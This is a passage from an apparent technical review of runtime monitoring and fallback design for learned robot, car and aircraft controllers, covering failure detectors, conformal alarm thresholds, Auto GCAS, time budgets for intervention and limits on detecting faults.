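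Exchangeability is also a strong assumption. If a hospital changes its lamps, successful runs may score higher than before, and the 5% bound no longer applies. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a monitor for such changes. Their robots follow written instructions, and the monitor estimates the risk of failure from the controller's internal signals. They added distracting objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the controller again, and included these runs in training and calibration.

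This improved detection in all four settings, two in simulation and two on a physical arm. But with one controller on the physical arm, the monitor's F1 score rose only from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With the other controller, the monitor's score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for flagging every run.

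### Results from the surgical robot

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on four tasks. In simulation, the robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. On a physical robot, it pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt, a small tube. The test set had 80 successful runs and 320 failed runs covering 20 kinds of failure. The controller failed on its own in 90 of the failed runs, and the researchers caused the failure in the other 230, for example by forcing the gripper open.

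The table compares scores from the robot's wrist camera, except for the ensemble score, which uses the outputs of controllers that receive both camera views. All thresholds come from the same 19 runs per task.

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| World model, backward transformation | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same without the robot's commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
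| Similar backward score for a single moment | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three controllers | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| World model, prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| World model, predicted uncertainty | 4.1% | 0% |

Three of the rows use the same world model and commands, so changing only the score can raise detection from 4% to 96%. Huang and colleagues suggest that prediction error penalises normal variation, and that predicted uncertainty does not depend on what actually happened.

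In replays of recorded runs, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was less than 0.1 seconds when artificial blood covered the view and about 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position.

The false-alarm rate of 2.5% comes from only two alarms in 80 runs, so the true rate could be almost 9%. When the team trained the monitor with four different random seeds, it detected 93.4% of failures on average and raised false alarms on 4.7% of successful runs. It detected 98.7% of the failures that the researchers had caused but only 87.8% of those that occurred naturally, which are closer to the failures that would occur in a hospital. All the demonstrations came from one operator, and none of the tests used real tissue.

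Detection depended heavily on the camera's position. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, the same method detected only 46.2% of failures, probably because the evidence of failure was concentrated around the tip of the instrument.

### Unusual inputs and failed tasks

Many anomaly monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is, but users mostly care whether the machine will fail. Guérin and colleagues raised this objection about perception networks, and robot experiments support it.

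In one of Agia's simulated tasks, two mobile robots close a box. When the boxes differed from those in training, the controller still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared image features with those from familiar runs flagged every run with the unfamiliar boxes, so their alarms did not distinguish failures from successes.

Failures can also occur when inputs look familiar. The table shows the surgical study's results for the world-model score and the single-moment score.

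| Failure | Camera | World-model score | Single-moment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood covers the view | Wrist | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Needle slips | Wrist | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Ring drifts sideways in the gripper | Wrist | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Camera image freezes | Wrist | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Needle starts in an unfamiliar position | Fixed | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

A frozen image is a perfectly ordinary image. It becomes suspicious only when the robot has commanded a movement and the picture stays the same. (Huang and colleagues note that a simple dedicated check would also detect this fault.)

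The last row of the table supports measuring unfamiliarity. The world-model score assesses a change relative to what came before, so if the scene is abnormal from the start, the next image may follow from it normally. When Huang and colleagues raised an alarm if either score exceeded its threshold, detection from the fixed camera rose from 46.2% to 64.1%, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

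Some researchers have responded to the objection by monitoring for failure more directly. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, checks for two symptoms of failure, one of which is erratic behaviour. The controller plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap. A robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but its plans should not keep alternating between the two.

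Sentinel repeatedly draws a batch of possible plans, measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of successive batches, and adds up these distances over the run. In the box task with unfamiliar boxes, this score detected 99% of failures and passed 93% of successes. But because the sum can only grow, a slow but successful run may trigger an alarm.

A controller can also carry out the wrong plan consistently. In tests dominated by such failures, the consistency score detected only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images. This second monitor receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and classifies whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors detected 93% of these failures, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%.

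On a physical robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. GPT-4o, one of the vision-language models Agia used, took an average of 14 seconds to respond, so it suited failures that develop slowly. Results also depend on the model and the task. In the surgical study, a smaller vision-language model with the wrist camera detected 17.8% of failures and raised false alarms on 16.2% of successful runs.

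Another approach is to train the monitor on failures. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) feeds a learned world model's predictions to a second network, which is trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. Training doesn't require labels for when each failure began. The alarm threshold varies during a run and is set by a form of conformal calibration on successful runs.

Foresight performed best on short tasks. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

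| Simulated benchmark | Average length of a run | Foresight's balanced accuracy | Best of the rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 steps | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Zhang and colleagues tried several false-alarm targets for every method and reported the one with the best balanced accuracy. Foresight's selected target was 2% on the two shorter benchmarks but 20% on the longest. A user has to choose the target in advance, so they would probably get somewhat worse results.

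On physical robots, the detector scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one with a probability between 0.79 and 0.93, depending on the robot and its controller. For a simpler version that judged each moment separately, the probability was 0.50 to 0.59, where guessing would give 0.50.

Foresight also depends on which controller produced its training runs. A detector trained on a controller called π0.5 worked well on another called ACT, with a probability of 0.94, but the probability was only 0.56 when the detector was trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a detector that has seen only ACT's runs may treat the start of a recovery as a failure. For example, in a task that requires picking up a toy lion and then a banana, ACT may fail after missing the lion, while π0.5 may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion.

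### When unfamiliar data look normal

A deeper objection is that monitors may not measure unfamiliarity reliably. In 2019, Nalisnick and co-authors reported that generative models assigned higher likelihoods to images from other datasets than to their own training data. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the likelihood is low would accept such images.

The Gaussian noise in the surgical monitor shows how a highly unusual image can get a low anomaly score. The likelihood of 2,048 independent Gaussian numbers is highest when they are all zero. But the sum of their squares almost always lies between about 1,850 and 2,250, so random noise is practically never close to all zeros. An image that mapped back to 2,048 zeros would therefore be extremely unusual, yet it would have the highest possible likelihood and the lowest possible anomaly score.

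One remedy is to raise an alarm for suspiciously low scores too. Conformal calibration allows this if the designers divide the false-alarm rate between an upper and a lower threshold. For a total rate of 5%, each threshold gets 2.5%, which requires at least 39 successful runs. With 39 runs, the upper threshold is the highest score in those runs and the lower threshold is the lowest. This would catch an image that turned into zeros, but an unfamiliar image whose score fell between the thresholds would still pass.

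Fang and co-authors found in 2022 that OOD detection is not learnable in some settings. More generally, no useful monitor can be guaranteed to detect every dangerous situation, because it must accept some range of inputs as normal, and a dangerous situation could produce only inputs within that range. Thin ice that looks exactly like a dry road is one example. Recordings of normal operation cannot rule out such situations.

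A monitor can still be useful without detecting every conceivable anomaly. Designers can list the failures they expect and measure how often the monitor detects each, as Huang and colleagues did for their 20 kinds. The results are good evidence about those failures but provide no bound for failures not on the list. Adding the robot's commands or another sensor to the monitor's inputs can also reveal hidden problems. For example, light braking would reveal the ice that the camera image doesn't show.

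### Prediction error as a trigger for relearning

An alarm can trigger retraining instead of a fallback. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) train a controller and a world model together with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains the controller mostly on the world model's predictions. During operation, the world model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards. The system later compares these predictions with what happened, and it begins retraining both the controller and the world model if the average error for either observations or rewards is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean.

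Three standard deviations is a low threshold for continuous monitoring. If successive errors were independent and Gaussian, a robot that checked one error 20 times per second would have a false alarm about every 18 seconds. The rolling mean can also follow a slow change, such as gradual wear, without the error ever exceeding the threshold.

In the first experiment, a simulated walking figure lost half the gear ratio in one joint. It was walking again within about two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped occasionally. When the right hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot was slowed to a third of its speed, the robot took about four minutes on average to walk steadily again. Retraining did not always work. In one run, the robot never settled and the system stopped retraining it.

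They then moved a controller from simulation to a physical one-tenth-scale car. The prediction error rose immediately, and the car drove jerkily and crashed. After about eight minutes of retraining, its driving stabilised.

The researchers next put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce friction. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error for the observations barely changed. The error in the predicted turning rate rose sharply, but averaging over all the variables hid the increase. If a system tracks 20 variables with similar errors and one error quadruples, the average rises by only 15%. A separate threshold for each variable would avoid this problem, as it does in residual checks with several sensors.

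Domberg and Schildbach assume that the controller is unreliable wherever the world model's error is high, because both learned from the same data. The experiment with the socks suggests that low error doesn't mean the controller is reliable, since the controller performed worse while the average error stayed low. They also acknowledge that a robot that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake several times before it stops making it. On a full-sized car, the system would have to hand control to a fallback before it could retrain.

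### A taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace, with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, combined several monitors in a system for aircraft on the ground. The work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The slide presentation *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design. A neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the steering follows this estimate. The monitoring system must keep the aircraft on the paved surface and should avoid stopping it unnecessarily.

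Three of the monitors estimate independently how far the aircraft is from the centreline.

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity measurements over time | By default |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
| Inertial sensors | Add up acceleration measurements over time | When both of the others are unavailable |

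The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. A GPS velocity error of 0.05 m/s produces a position error of 1.5 m after 30 seconds. A constant inertial sensor error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 1.5 m after about 17 seconds and 6 m after about 35 seconds. The vision monitor measures the position directly, so the system uses it to reset the GPS estimate.

The contingency manager then chooses between normal operation, a slower speed and a halt, based on the aircraft's current distance from the centreline and where it would come to rest if it stopped. In a similar task, Boeing's TaxiNet network had to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

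Suppose an aircraft is 0.5 m from the line, points 3 degrees away from it and can brake at 2 m/s². At 10 m/s, it needs 25 m to stop and drifts another 1.3 m sideways, which takes it past the 1.5 m limit. At 5 m/s, it needs only about 6 m and ends up 0.8 m from the line. Slowing down early can therefore make a halt unnecessary. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall.

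A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The system uses the resulting out-of-distribution (OOD) score to decide when to resume normal operation after slowing or halting, but an unfamiliar image alone does not stop the aircraft.

The team tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon, and another was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 16:00. According to Cofer, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. With the afternoon network, the system slowed or halted the aircraft because of its predicted distance from the centreline. The presentation gives no error figures, number of runs or false-alarm rate, so it shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

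The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and the software that chooses the response, with proofs that both are correct. The proofs cover the decisions but not the sensor readings behind them. If the GPS position were wrong by 3 m but its reported error were small, the software could follow its specification and choose normal operation while the aircraft left the runway.

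*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer landing system that also checks its network's output by geometry. The system combines the network's own uncertainty estimates with a residual check adapted from GPS receivers. Such a check needs more measurements than unknowns. For example, the positions of four runway corners in an image provide eight numbers, while an aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns. If no aircraft position and orientation fits all eight numbers well, the measured position of at least one corner must be wrong.

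Cofer asks whether designers can always find monitors and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. For the taxiing aircraft they could, because GPS and a painted line provide the same information as the network by other means. A surgical robot has no second source of information about whether its grip on a needle is secure, so its monitor has to learn what a secure grip looks like from the same cameras that guide the controller.

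## The fallback: time to act, recovery and return

An alarm must leave the fallback enough time to act, so designers have to work out in advance how much time it needs.

### The time budget

The monitor takes time to detect a fault, the switch takes time to change controllers, and the fallback takes time to bring the machine to safety. The total must be shorter than the time to the first violation of a safety limit.

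Suppose the braking car's camera fails and its controller holds the speed at 20 m/s towards the obstacle. The monitor takes 0.5 s to raise an alarm and the switch takes 0.1 s to engage the brakes, so the car covers 12 m before it starts to slow. It needs another 25 m to stop on a dry road. The fallback therefore prevents the collision only if the car is at least 37 m from the obstacle when the fault begins.

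For a car, the budget is easier to work out in metres than in seconds, because braking also postpones the collision. A car 37 m from an obstacle would hit it after 1.85 s if it held its speed. Detection, switching and braking take 3.1 s, yet the car stops just in time. Seconds work better when the fallback can't postpone the deadline, as when a drone must land before its battery runs out.

| Situation at 20 m/s | Distance before braking starts | Stopping distance | Total |
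|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, detection takes 0.5 s | 12 m | 25 m | 37 m |
| The faulty controller accelerates at 3 m/s² | 12.5 m | 29.7 m | 42 m |
| Wet road | 12 m | 50 m | 62 m |
| Detection takes 1.2 s | 26 m | 25 m | 51 m |
| Detection takes 14 s | 282 m | 25 m | 307 m |

The last row uses GPT-4o's average response time in Agia's robot tests.

A time budget based on the average delay is also too optimistic. If each sample has a one-in-five chance of triggering the alarm and the monitor takes ten samples per second, the average delay is 0.5 s. But about one time in ten, the delay is longer than a second, and the car travels at least 10 m further than planned before the alarm triggers.

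*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what designers should specify for every condition they monitor. The table applies this list to the car's camera, using invented values.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The camera's estimate of the gap is correct to within 1.5 m |
| Signal and update rate | The difference between the camera's and the radar's estimates, ten times per second |
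| Threshold | More than 2 m in three samples in a row |
| Response and deadline | Full braking within 0.6 s of the start of the fault |
| Authority | The monitor may stop the car, but an operator must approve its return to normal driving |

Writing down the deadline shows whether the threshold conflicts with it. Waiting for three samples takes up to 0.3 s, which leaves enough time to switch. Waiting for ten would cause fewer false alarms, but the car would miss its deadline by at least 0.4 s.

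The last row matters because people react too slowly to prevent many collisions and falls. In the framework, automatic protection handles those, and people make the decisions that allow time for thought, such as how to recover. A person who takes over needs to know the machine's current state, the hazard, the available actions and the time left, none of which an emergency button alone provides.

### Planning a way out before the alarm

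The car can always brake, but other machines may have no safe response at the moment of the alarm. If a delivery drone's camera fails above a busy road, landing immediately is dangerous, and the drone can no longer see where else to land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem by restricting what the drone may do while its camera still works.

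Sinha and colleagues' method builds on model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC planner uses a model to choose a sequence of commands for the near future, sends only the first, and then plans again. They also require that a path to a recovery set always remain open.

A recovery set contains safe states in which the machine can remain without the sensor that failed. In symbols, every state x in the set and every allowed disturbance w must satisfy

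f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R.

Here X_R is the recovery set, g(x) is what the remaining sensors measure, π is a simple recovery policy that uses only those measurements, and f is the model that predicts the next state. For the drone, X_R could contain all states in which it has landed away from the road. In those states, π would keep the motors off, and the drone wouldn't need a camera to avoid obstacles.

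Designers also set a limit on the perception network's error in normal operation. Each control cycle then has four steps:

1. The perception network estimates the state from the camera image.
2. The planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command. The normal plan pursues the goal. The fallback plan uses only the remaining sensors, and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps for every allowed disturbance and every estimation error within the limit.
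3. The system sends the shared command and stores the rest of the fallback plan.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the system follows the stored plan into the recovery set, where the recovery policy takes over. Otherwise the cycle starts again.

Suppose the car's camera may misjudge distances by up to 1.5 m. If the car holds its speed for another 0.1 s and then brakes without the camera, it travels 2 m before braking and 25 m while braking. The planner therefore lets it hold its speed only if the camera shows a gap of at least 28.5 m. A larger error limit would make normal driving more cautious, while a smaller one would cause more alarms.

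Black-Box Simplex also stores a safe sequence of commands, but its safety check uses full knowledge of the state. Sinha and colleagues prove that their system stays within its limits if it starts with a valid plan and the alarm comes no later than the first estimate whose error exceeds the error bound. After the alarm, the estimate may be wrong by any amount, because the fallback doesn't use it.

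The simulations used a drone that drifts in the wind at about 0.33 m/s and loses its vision during flight. In one scenario, vision failed while the drone was descending to land. The stored plan took it back up into open space, while a planner that assumed vision would always work crashed the drone. In another scenario, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down on the near side and crossed only once it had a plan that would land it safely on the far side. With a comparison system that worked out its fallback only after vision failed, the drone came down on the road.

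In both scenarios, Sinha and colleagues gave the drone a perfect monitor. These simulations therefore test the planning but not the detection.

### Calibrating the alarm on failures

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. An aircraft had to taxi while staying within 6 m of the runway's centreline. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading. In 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's errors grew immediately, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

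The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires only a speed measurement. Sinha and colleagues' monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the anomaly score. They recorded 100 runs in varied conditions and used the simulator's true position to identify when the network's error exceeded 1.3 m or 7 degrees. For each run with such a fault, they took the anomaly score when the fault began.

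The threshold comes from ranking those scores. With 99 recorded faults and a target of 5% missed faults, the monitor raises an alarm if a new score is higher than at least five of the recorded ones. It therefore misses at most 5% of new faults from the same conditions. The published bound is slightly looser, at 5% plus 1/(99 + 1), or 6%.

Calibrating on failures limits missed alarms, and the number of false alarms then depends on the quality of the anomaly score. The surgical robot's calibration instead used successful runs to limit false alarms.

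The method also needs many recorded failures, at least 20 for a total risk of 5% and at least 1,000 for a risk of 0.1%. Hobbs and colleagues report that airworthiness rules for commercial aircraft limit the most serious failures to one in a billion flight hours. No team could demonstrate that rate by collecting failures this way.

In 900 test runs, the share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting. The false-alarm rate was close to zero for risk targets as low as 5%. With a 10% target, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs the system stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. These are good results from 100 calibration runs, but the test conditions came from the same distribution as the calibration conditions. If the weather is different in deployment, the bound grows by a term that designers can't estimate tightly without further assumptions.

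Sinha and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The system sometimes stops an aircraft that would have stayed on the runway, because the monitor looks for perception errors and not all of them lead to accidents. The system also can't return to normal operation after an alarm. The proof covers only the first fault in each run, so allowing a return would require further analysis of what might happen afterwards.

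### The ground-collision system in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has both a fallback that works in service and a way to return control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the system's rescue of the unconscious F-16 pilot to 5 May. The aircraft was descending at more than 900 feet per second. The pilot's instructor first radioed an order to recover when the aircraft was at 12,500 feet and repeated it twice, the last time at 9,000 feet, just as the automatic system took over. Those calls took roughly four seconds of the available time and had no effect on the aircraft.

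The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, and compares it with a terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The F-16 always uses this manoeuvre. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, engineers can verify it in advance, the onboard computer has less to calculate, and pilots recognise it from their training.

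The designers ranked the collision-avoidance system's requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. To avoid doing harm, the system must not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation system gave a false orientation, for example, the manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, the system must stay inactive during landings, and pilots can turn it off.

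A recovery that begins too early also interferes. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to define a nuisance activation as one that comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. At the rate of descent in the 2016 rescue, an aircraft would drop about 1,350 feet in that time. One pilot predicted that a single false activation would lead pilots to switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

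According to Air Combat Command, development tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests were representative, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That account is undated but mentions the system's move to the F-35 in 2019, so the current total may be higher.

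This record is strong evidence that a simple fallback can work when its model is accurate, but it provides little evidence about mismatches in the physics.

### Returning control

A latched design returns control only after a separate release condition is met, while an unlatched one returns it as soon as the alarm clears. Auto GCAS stays latched only until the aircraft is on a path that clears the terrain, whereas other systems stay latched until a person resets them.

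An unlatched system can switch rapidly back and forth, which is called chatter. Suppose spray on the car's camera makes the anomaly score exceed its threshold on every other sample. The car brakes fully for 0.1 s, holds its speed for 0.1 s, and repeats this until it stops. This undermines the fallback's safety proof, which assumes that the car brakes continuously and stops in 25 m. With chatter, the car needs about 49 m.

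Latching until the car stands still prevents this, but a false alarm that lasts for one sample then stops the car instead of slowing it by 0.8 m/s. Two compromises are separate thresholds for taking and returning control, like those of the pendulum, and a minimum time in fallback mode.

An alarm can stop while the fault remains. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a machine resume normal operation only after the cause is gone and an authorized person has approved the return. The machine may first have to recalibrate a sensor, look at the scene again or wait for an inspection. The paper also recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts, since each may add wear, delay or unwanted contact.

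*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical reason to limit repeated attempts. It considers a primary controller that proposes another command whenever the monitor rejects one. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5% of the time, and its errors are independent. If the controller proposes ten unsafe commands, the probability that the monitor accepts at least one is 40%, and with fifty it is 92%. The paper recommends that the monitor first certify a set of commands, with a limit on the probability that the set contains any unsafe one. The controller can then choose any command from the set without raising the risk.

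They also prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve when two situations produce similar measurements but require different decisions:

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the risk of certifying an unsafe command, and β is the allowed probability of failing to permit a safe one. The distance δ describes how well the measurements distinguish the situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

The result applies to the decision to return control. Suppose normal driving is safe with a clean camera lens but not with a dirty one, and δ is 0.3. If the system returns control in 90% of cases with a clean lens, β is 0.1 and α must be at least 0.6, so it would also return control in at least 60% of cases with a dirty lens. A better threshold can't remove this tradeoff. The car needs more informative measurements, such as camera images of a known test pattern taken before it drives on.

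### What the fallback assumes

The methods so far guarantee safety only if the fallback works. Sinha and colleagues assume that the measurements the fallback uses are exact at all times. In the taxiing simulation, the speed reading must therefore be correct, and the model must also describe the brakes accurately. These assumptions can still hold when only the camera fails, but a fault that also affects the speed sensor violates them.

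Wan and colleagues include the fallback's safety in an assumption they call the design-time certificate. They bound the probability of a safety violation over a whole run by the sum of the monitor's risks at each step plus η, the probability that the certificate fails. If the monitor makes 36,000 decisions in an hour with a risk of one in ten million each, those risks add up to 0.36%. If η is 1%, the total bound is 1.36%, and even a perfect monitor would reduce it only to 1%. The bound holds however badly the primary controller behaves. But the paper leaves open how to obtain the certificate, so engineers still have to do most of the work of verifying the fallback.

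Auto GCAS checks some of its assumptions and does not act if a supporting subsystem has failed. This is sensible in an aircraft with a pilot, who can still pull up. A machine without a pilot needs another fallback that doesn't depend on the failed part.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping may be unsafe for some robots, even though it seems the obvious fallback for many machines. A balancing robot may fall over if its motors stop, and other robots may be carrying a person or holding something hot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests task-specific responses, such as setting down a load, retreating slowly or holding a stable posture.

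A car can also create a hazard by stopping. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m apart. The rear driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so the rear car needs about 63 m to stop. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, which leaves the rear car only 45 m, and the cars collide. Braking at 3 m/s² would prevent the collision, but the front car would then need 67 m to stop. Full braking may still be the right response to an obstacle 30 m away, but not to a vague anomaly when the road ahead is empty.

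Driving more slowly is often a better first response. At 5 m/s, the car needs less than 5 m for detection, switching and a full stop. But the reduced mode must have its own limits. If the car relies on radar after its camera fails, designers have to show that the radar detects obstacles early enough at 5 m/s.

A fallback can also keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from completing its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a planner that sometimes skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used too much of its fuel budget. These errors don't necessarily cause a collision, so a check of driving safety accepts them. Their monitor predicts both driving safety and mission progress over the next few steps. If it predicts that either will fail, a fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. They ran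 each method 108 times.

| Method | Missions completed | Detection rate for mission faults | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Check of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The check of the current mission state shows why the time budget matters. It detected 41% of the faults, but a car using it completed no more missions than a car without a monitor, because the check often intervened after the mission was already in trouble. Simplex scored zero on detection because the version tested had no information about checkpoints or fuel, so the comparison is weak evidence about Simplex in general. Even with prediction, 27% of missions failed, and all the tests took place in a fairly simple driving simulator.

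### Choosing among several fallbacks

A system with several fallbacks can cover more situations than a system with only one. For example, a car could swerve into the next lane instead of braking. The table compares the distance a car needs to stop with the distance it needs to move 3 m sideways, assuming the tyres provide the same maximum acceleration in either direction.

| Speed and road | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve |
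|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, dry | 6 m | 12 m |
| 20 m/s, dry | 25 m | 24 m |
| 20 m/s, wet | 50 m | 35 m |
| 30 m/s, dry | 56 m | 37 m |

If the next lane is free, a system with both fallbacks can leave the primary controller in charge for longer, because it doesn't have to act until its last option is about to disappear. An air-to-air version of the F-16 system considers nine manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to combine fallbacks for different hazards. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both another aircraft and the ground, but it takes more time and money to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify one by one, but they may conflict. For example, an aircraft that responds to the most urgent hazard first may avoid the ground and then fly into a forbidden zone.

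*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex system that chooses among several verified fallbacks as conditions change. The example is a wheeled robot following a path, whose motion relative to the path depends on its speed and on how sharply the path bends. A single set of recoverable states valid for all conditions has to allow for the worst of them, so the system would intervene too early on easier stretches.

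Jäger and colleagues therefore divide the conditions into ranges and compute the recoverable states for each range before deployment. They start with a core region in which the fallback provably brings the robot back to its path, then add states from which the fallback is certain to bring the robot into the core. During operation, the decision module combines the stored results that apply to the current conditions. It can also switch between fallbacks, for example to recover faster.

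The team tested the design in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot. They report that it remained safe when they injected faults and when the controller was a neural network trained to imitate another one. The decision module, which chooses the fallback, took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, less than a tenth of the control period.

But choosing by context also assumes that the system has identified the context correctly. On the wet road with a gap of 40 m, the car must swerve because it can't stop in time. If its model still describes a dry road, it will brake instead. A car that has just lost its camera also can't check whether the next lane is free. It can swerve safely only if it checked the lane before the failure and the lane stays free until the manoeuvre ends.

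## Mismatches that the monitor cannot see

A car that can no longer stop in time on a wet road may still be able to swerve, but only if it has detected that the road is wet. Until it brakes hard, its speed and distance readings are the same as on a dry road, so no change to the monitor's threshold or algorithm can reveal the difference.

### When a mismatch is undetectable

A mismatch is undetectable if the model could have produced the same measurements, given some permitted starting state and some permitted disturbance. Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this condition into a test that designers can run before deployment. They call a fault T-detectable if no record of commands and measurements, T samples long, could come from both the normal model and a model of the fault. Any T samples recorded under such a fault contradict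 the normal model, so the detection delay is at most T samples. If a record could come from both models, a monitor that receives it can't distinguish the fault from normal operation.

A related concept, observability, describes whether measurements over time are enough to determine a system's internal state. A car that repeatedly measures its gap to a stationary obstacle can calculate its speed from the changes, but a car that measures only its speed can't calculate the gap, because the same speeds fit any starting gap. If the second car's initial estimate of the gap is 10 m too long, it can drive all the way to the obstacle without any reading contradicting the estimate.

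Harirchi and Ozay remark that a fault may not matter much in practice if it never leads to an abnormal record. This is reasonable for a fault that never affects the machine's behaviour, but a fault can be harmless under the commands sent so far and dangerous under the next one. Their definition of T-detectability covers every permitted sequence of commands, including one in which the car never brakes, so the wet road is not T-detectable for any T. They acknowledge that only a limited class of systems and faults has this property.

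### Variables that no sensor measures

A slow leak of brake fluid has no effect on braking until the reservoir is nearly empty. A monitor that compares commanded and measured deceleration gets normal results for weeks, and then the brakes fail. *Non-linear estimation is easy* (2007) gives the general rule that a fault is detectable only if it influences the system's output. A float switch in the reservoir makes the leak detectable because it adds an output that depends on the fluid level.

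A fault can also influence the output and still be undetectable, if something harmless has the same influence. Suppose the car's brakes lose some of their force, and the model allows for an unknown slope. The speed sensor registers only the combined effect of the slope and the lost braking, so a monitor can attribute any shortfall to a descent. Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, gives an exact condition for linear systems without noise. A fault is detectable if and only if

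rank [G_d G_f] > rank G_d,

where G_d describes how the disturbances affect the measurements and G_f how the fault affects them. The rank counts the independent patterns of measurements that these influences can create. With only a speed sensor, slope and brake fault create the same pattern, so both ranks are 1. If the car also has a sensor for the slope, a descent changes both readings while a brake fault changes only the speed. The rank on the left is then 2, and the fault is detectable.

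Varga's condition lets the disturbance take any value. But if the designers know that no road on the route descends more steeply than 10%, which would reduce deceleration by about 1 m/s², the speed sensor alone can reveal a brake fault that reduces it by 3 m/s².

### Faults that the situation has not exercised

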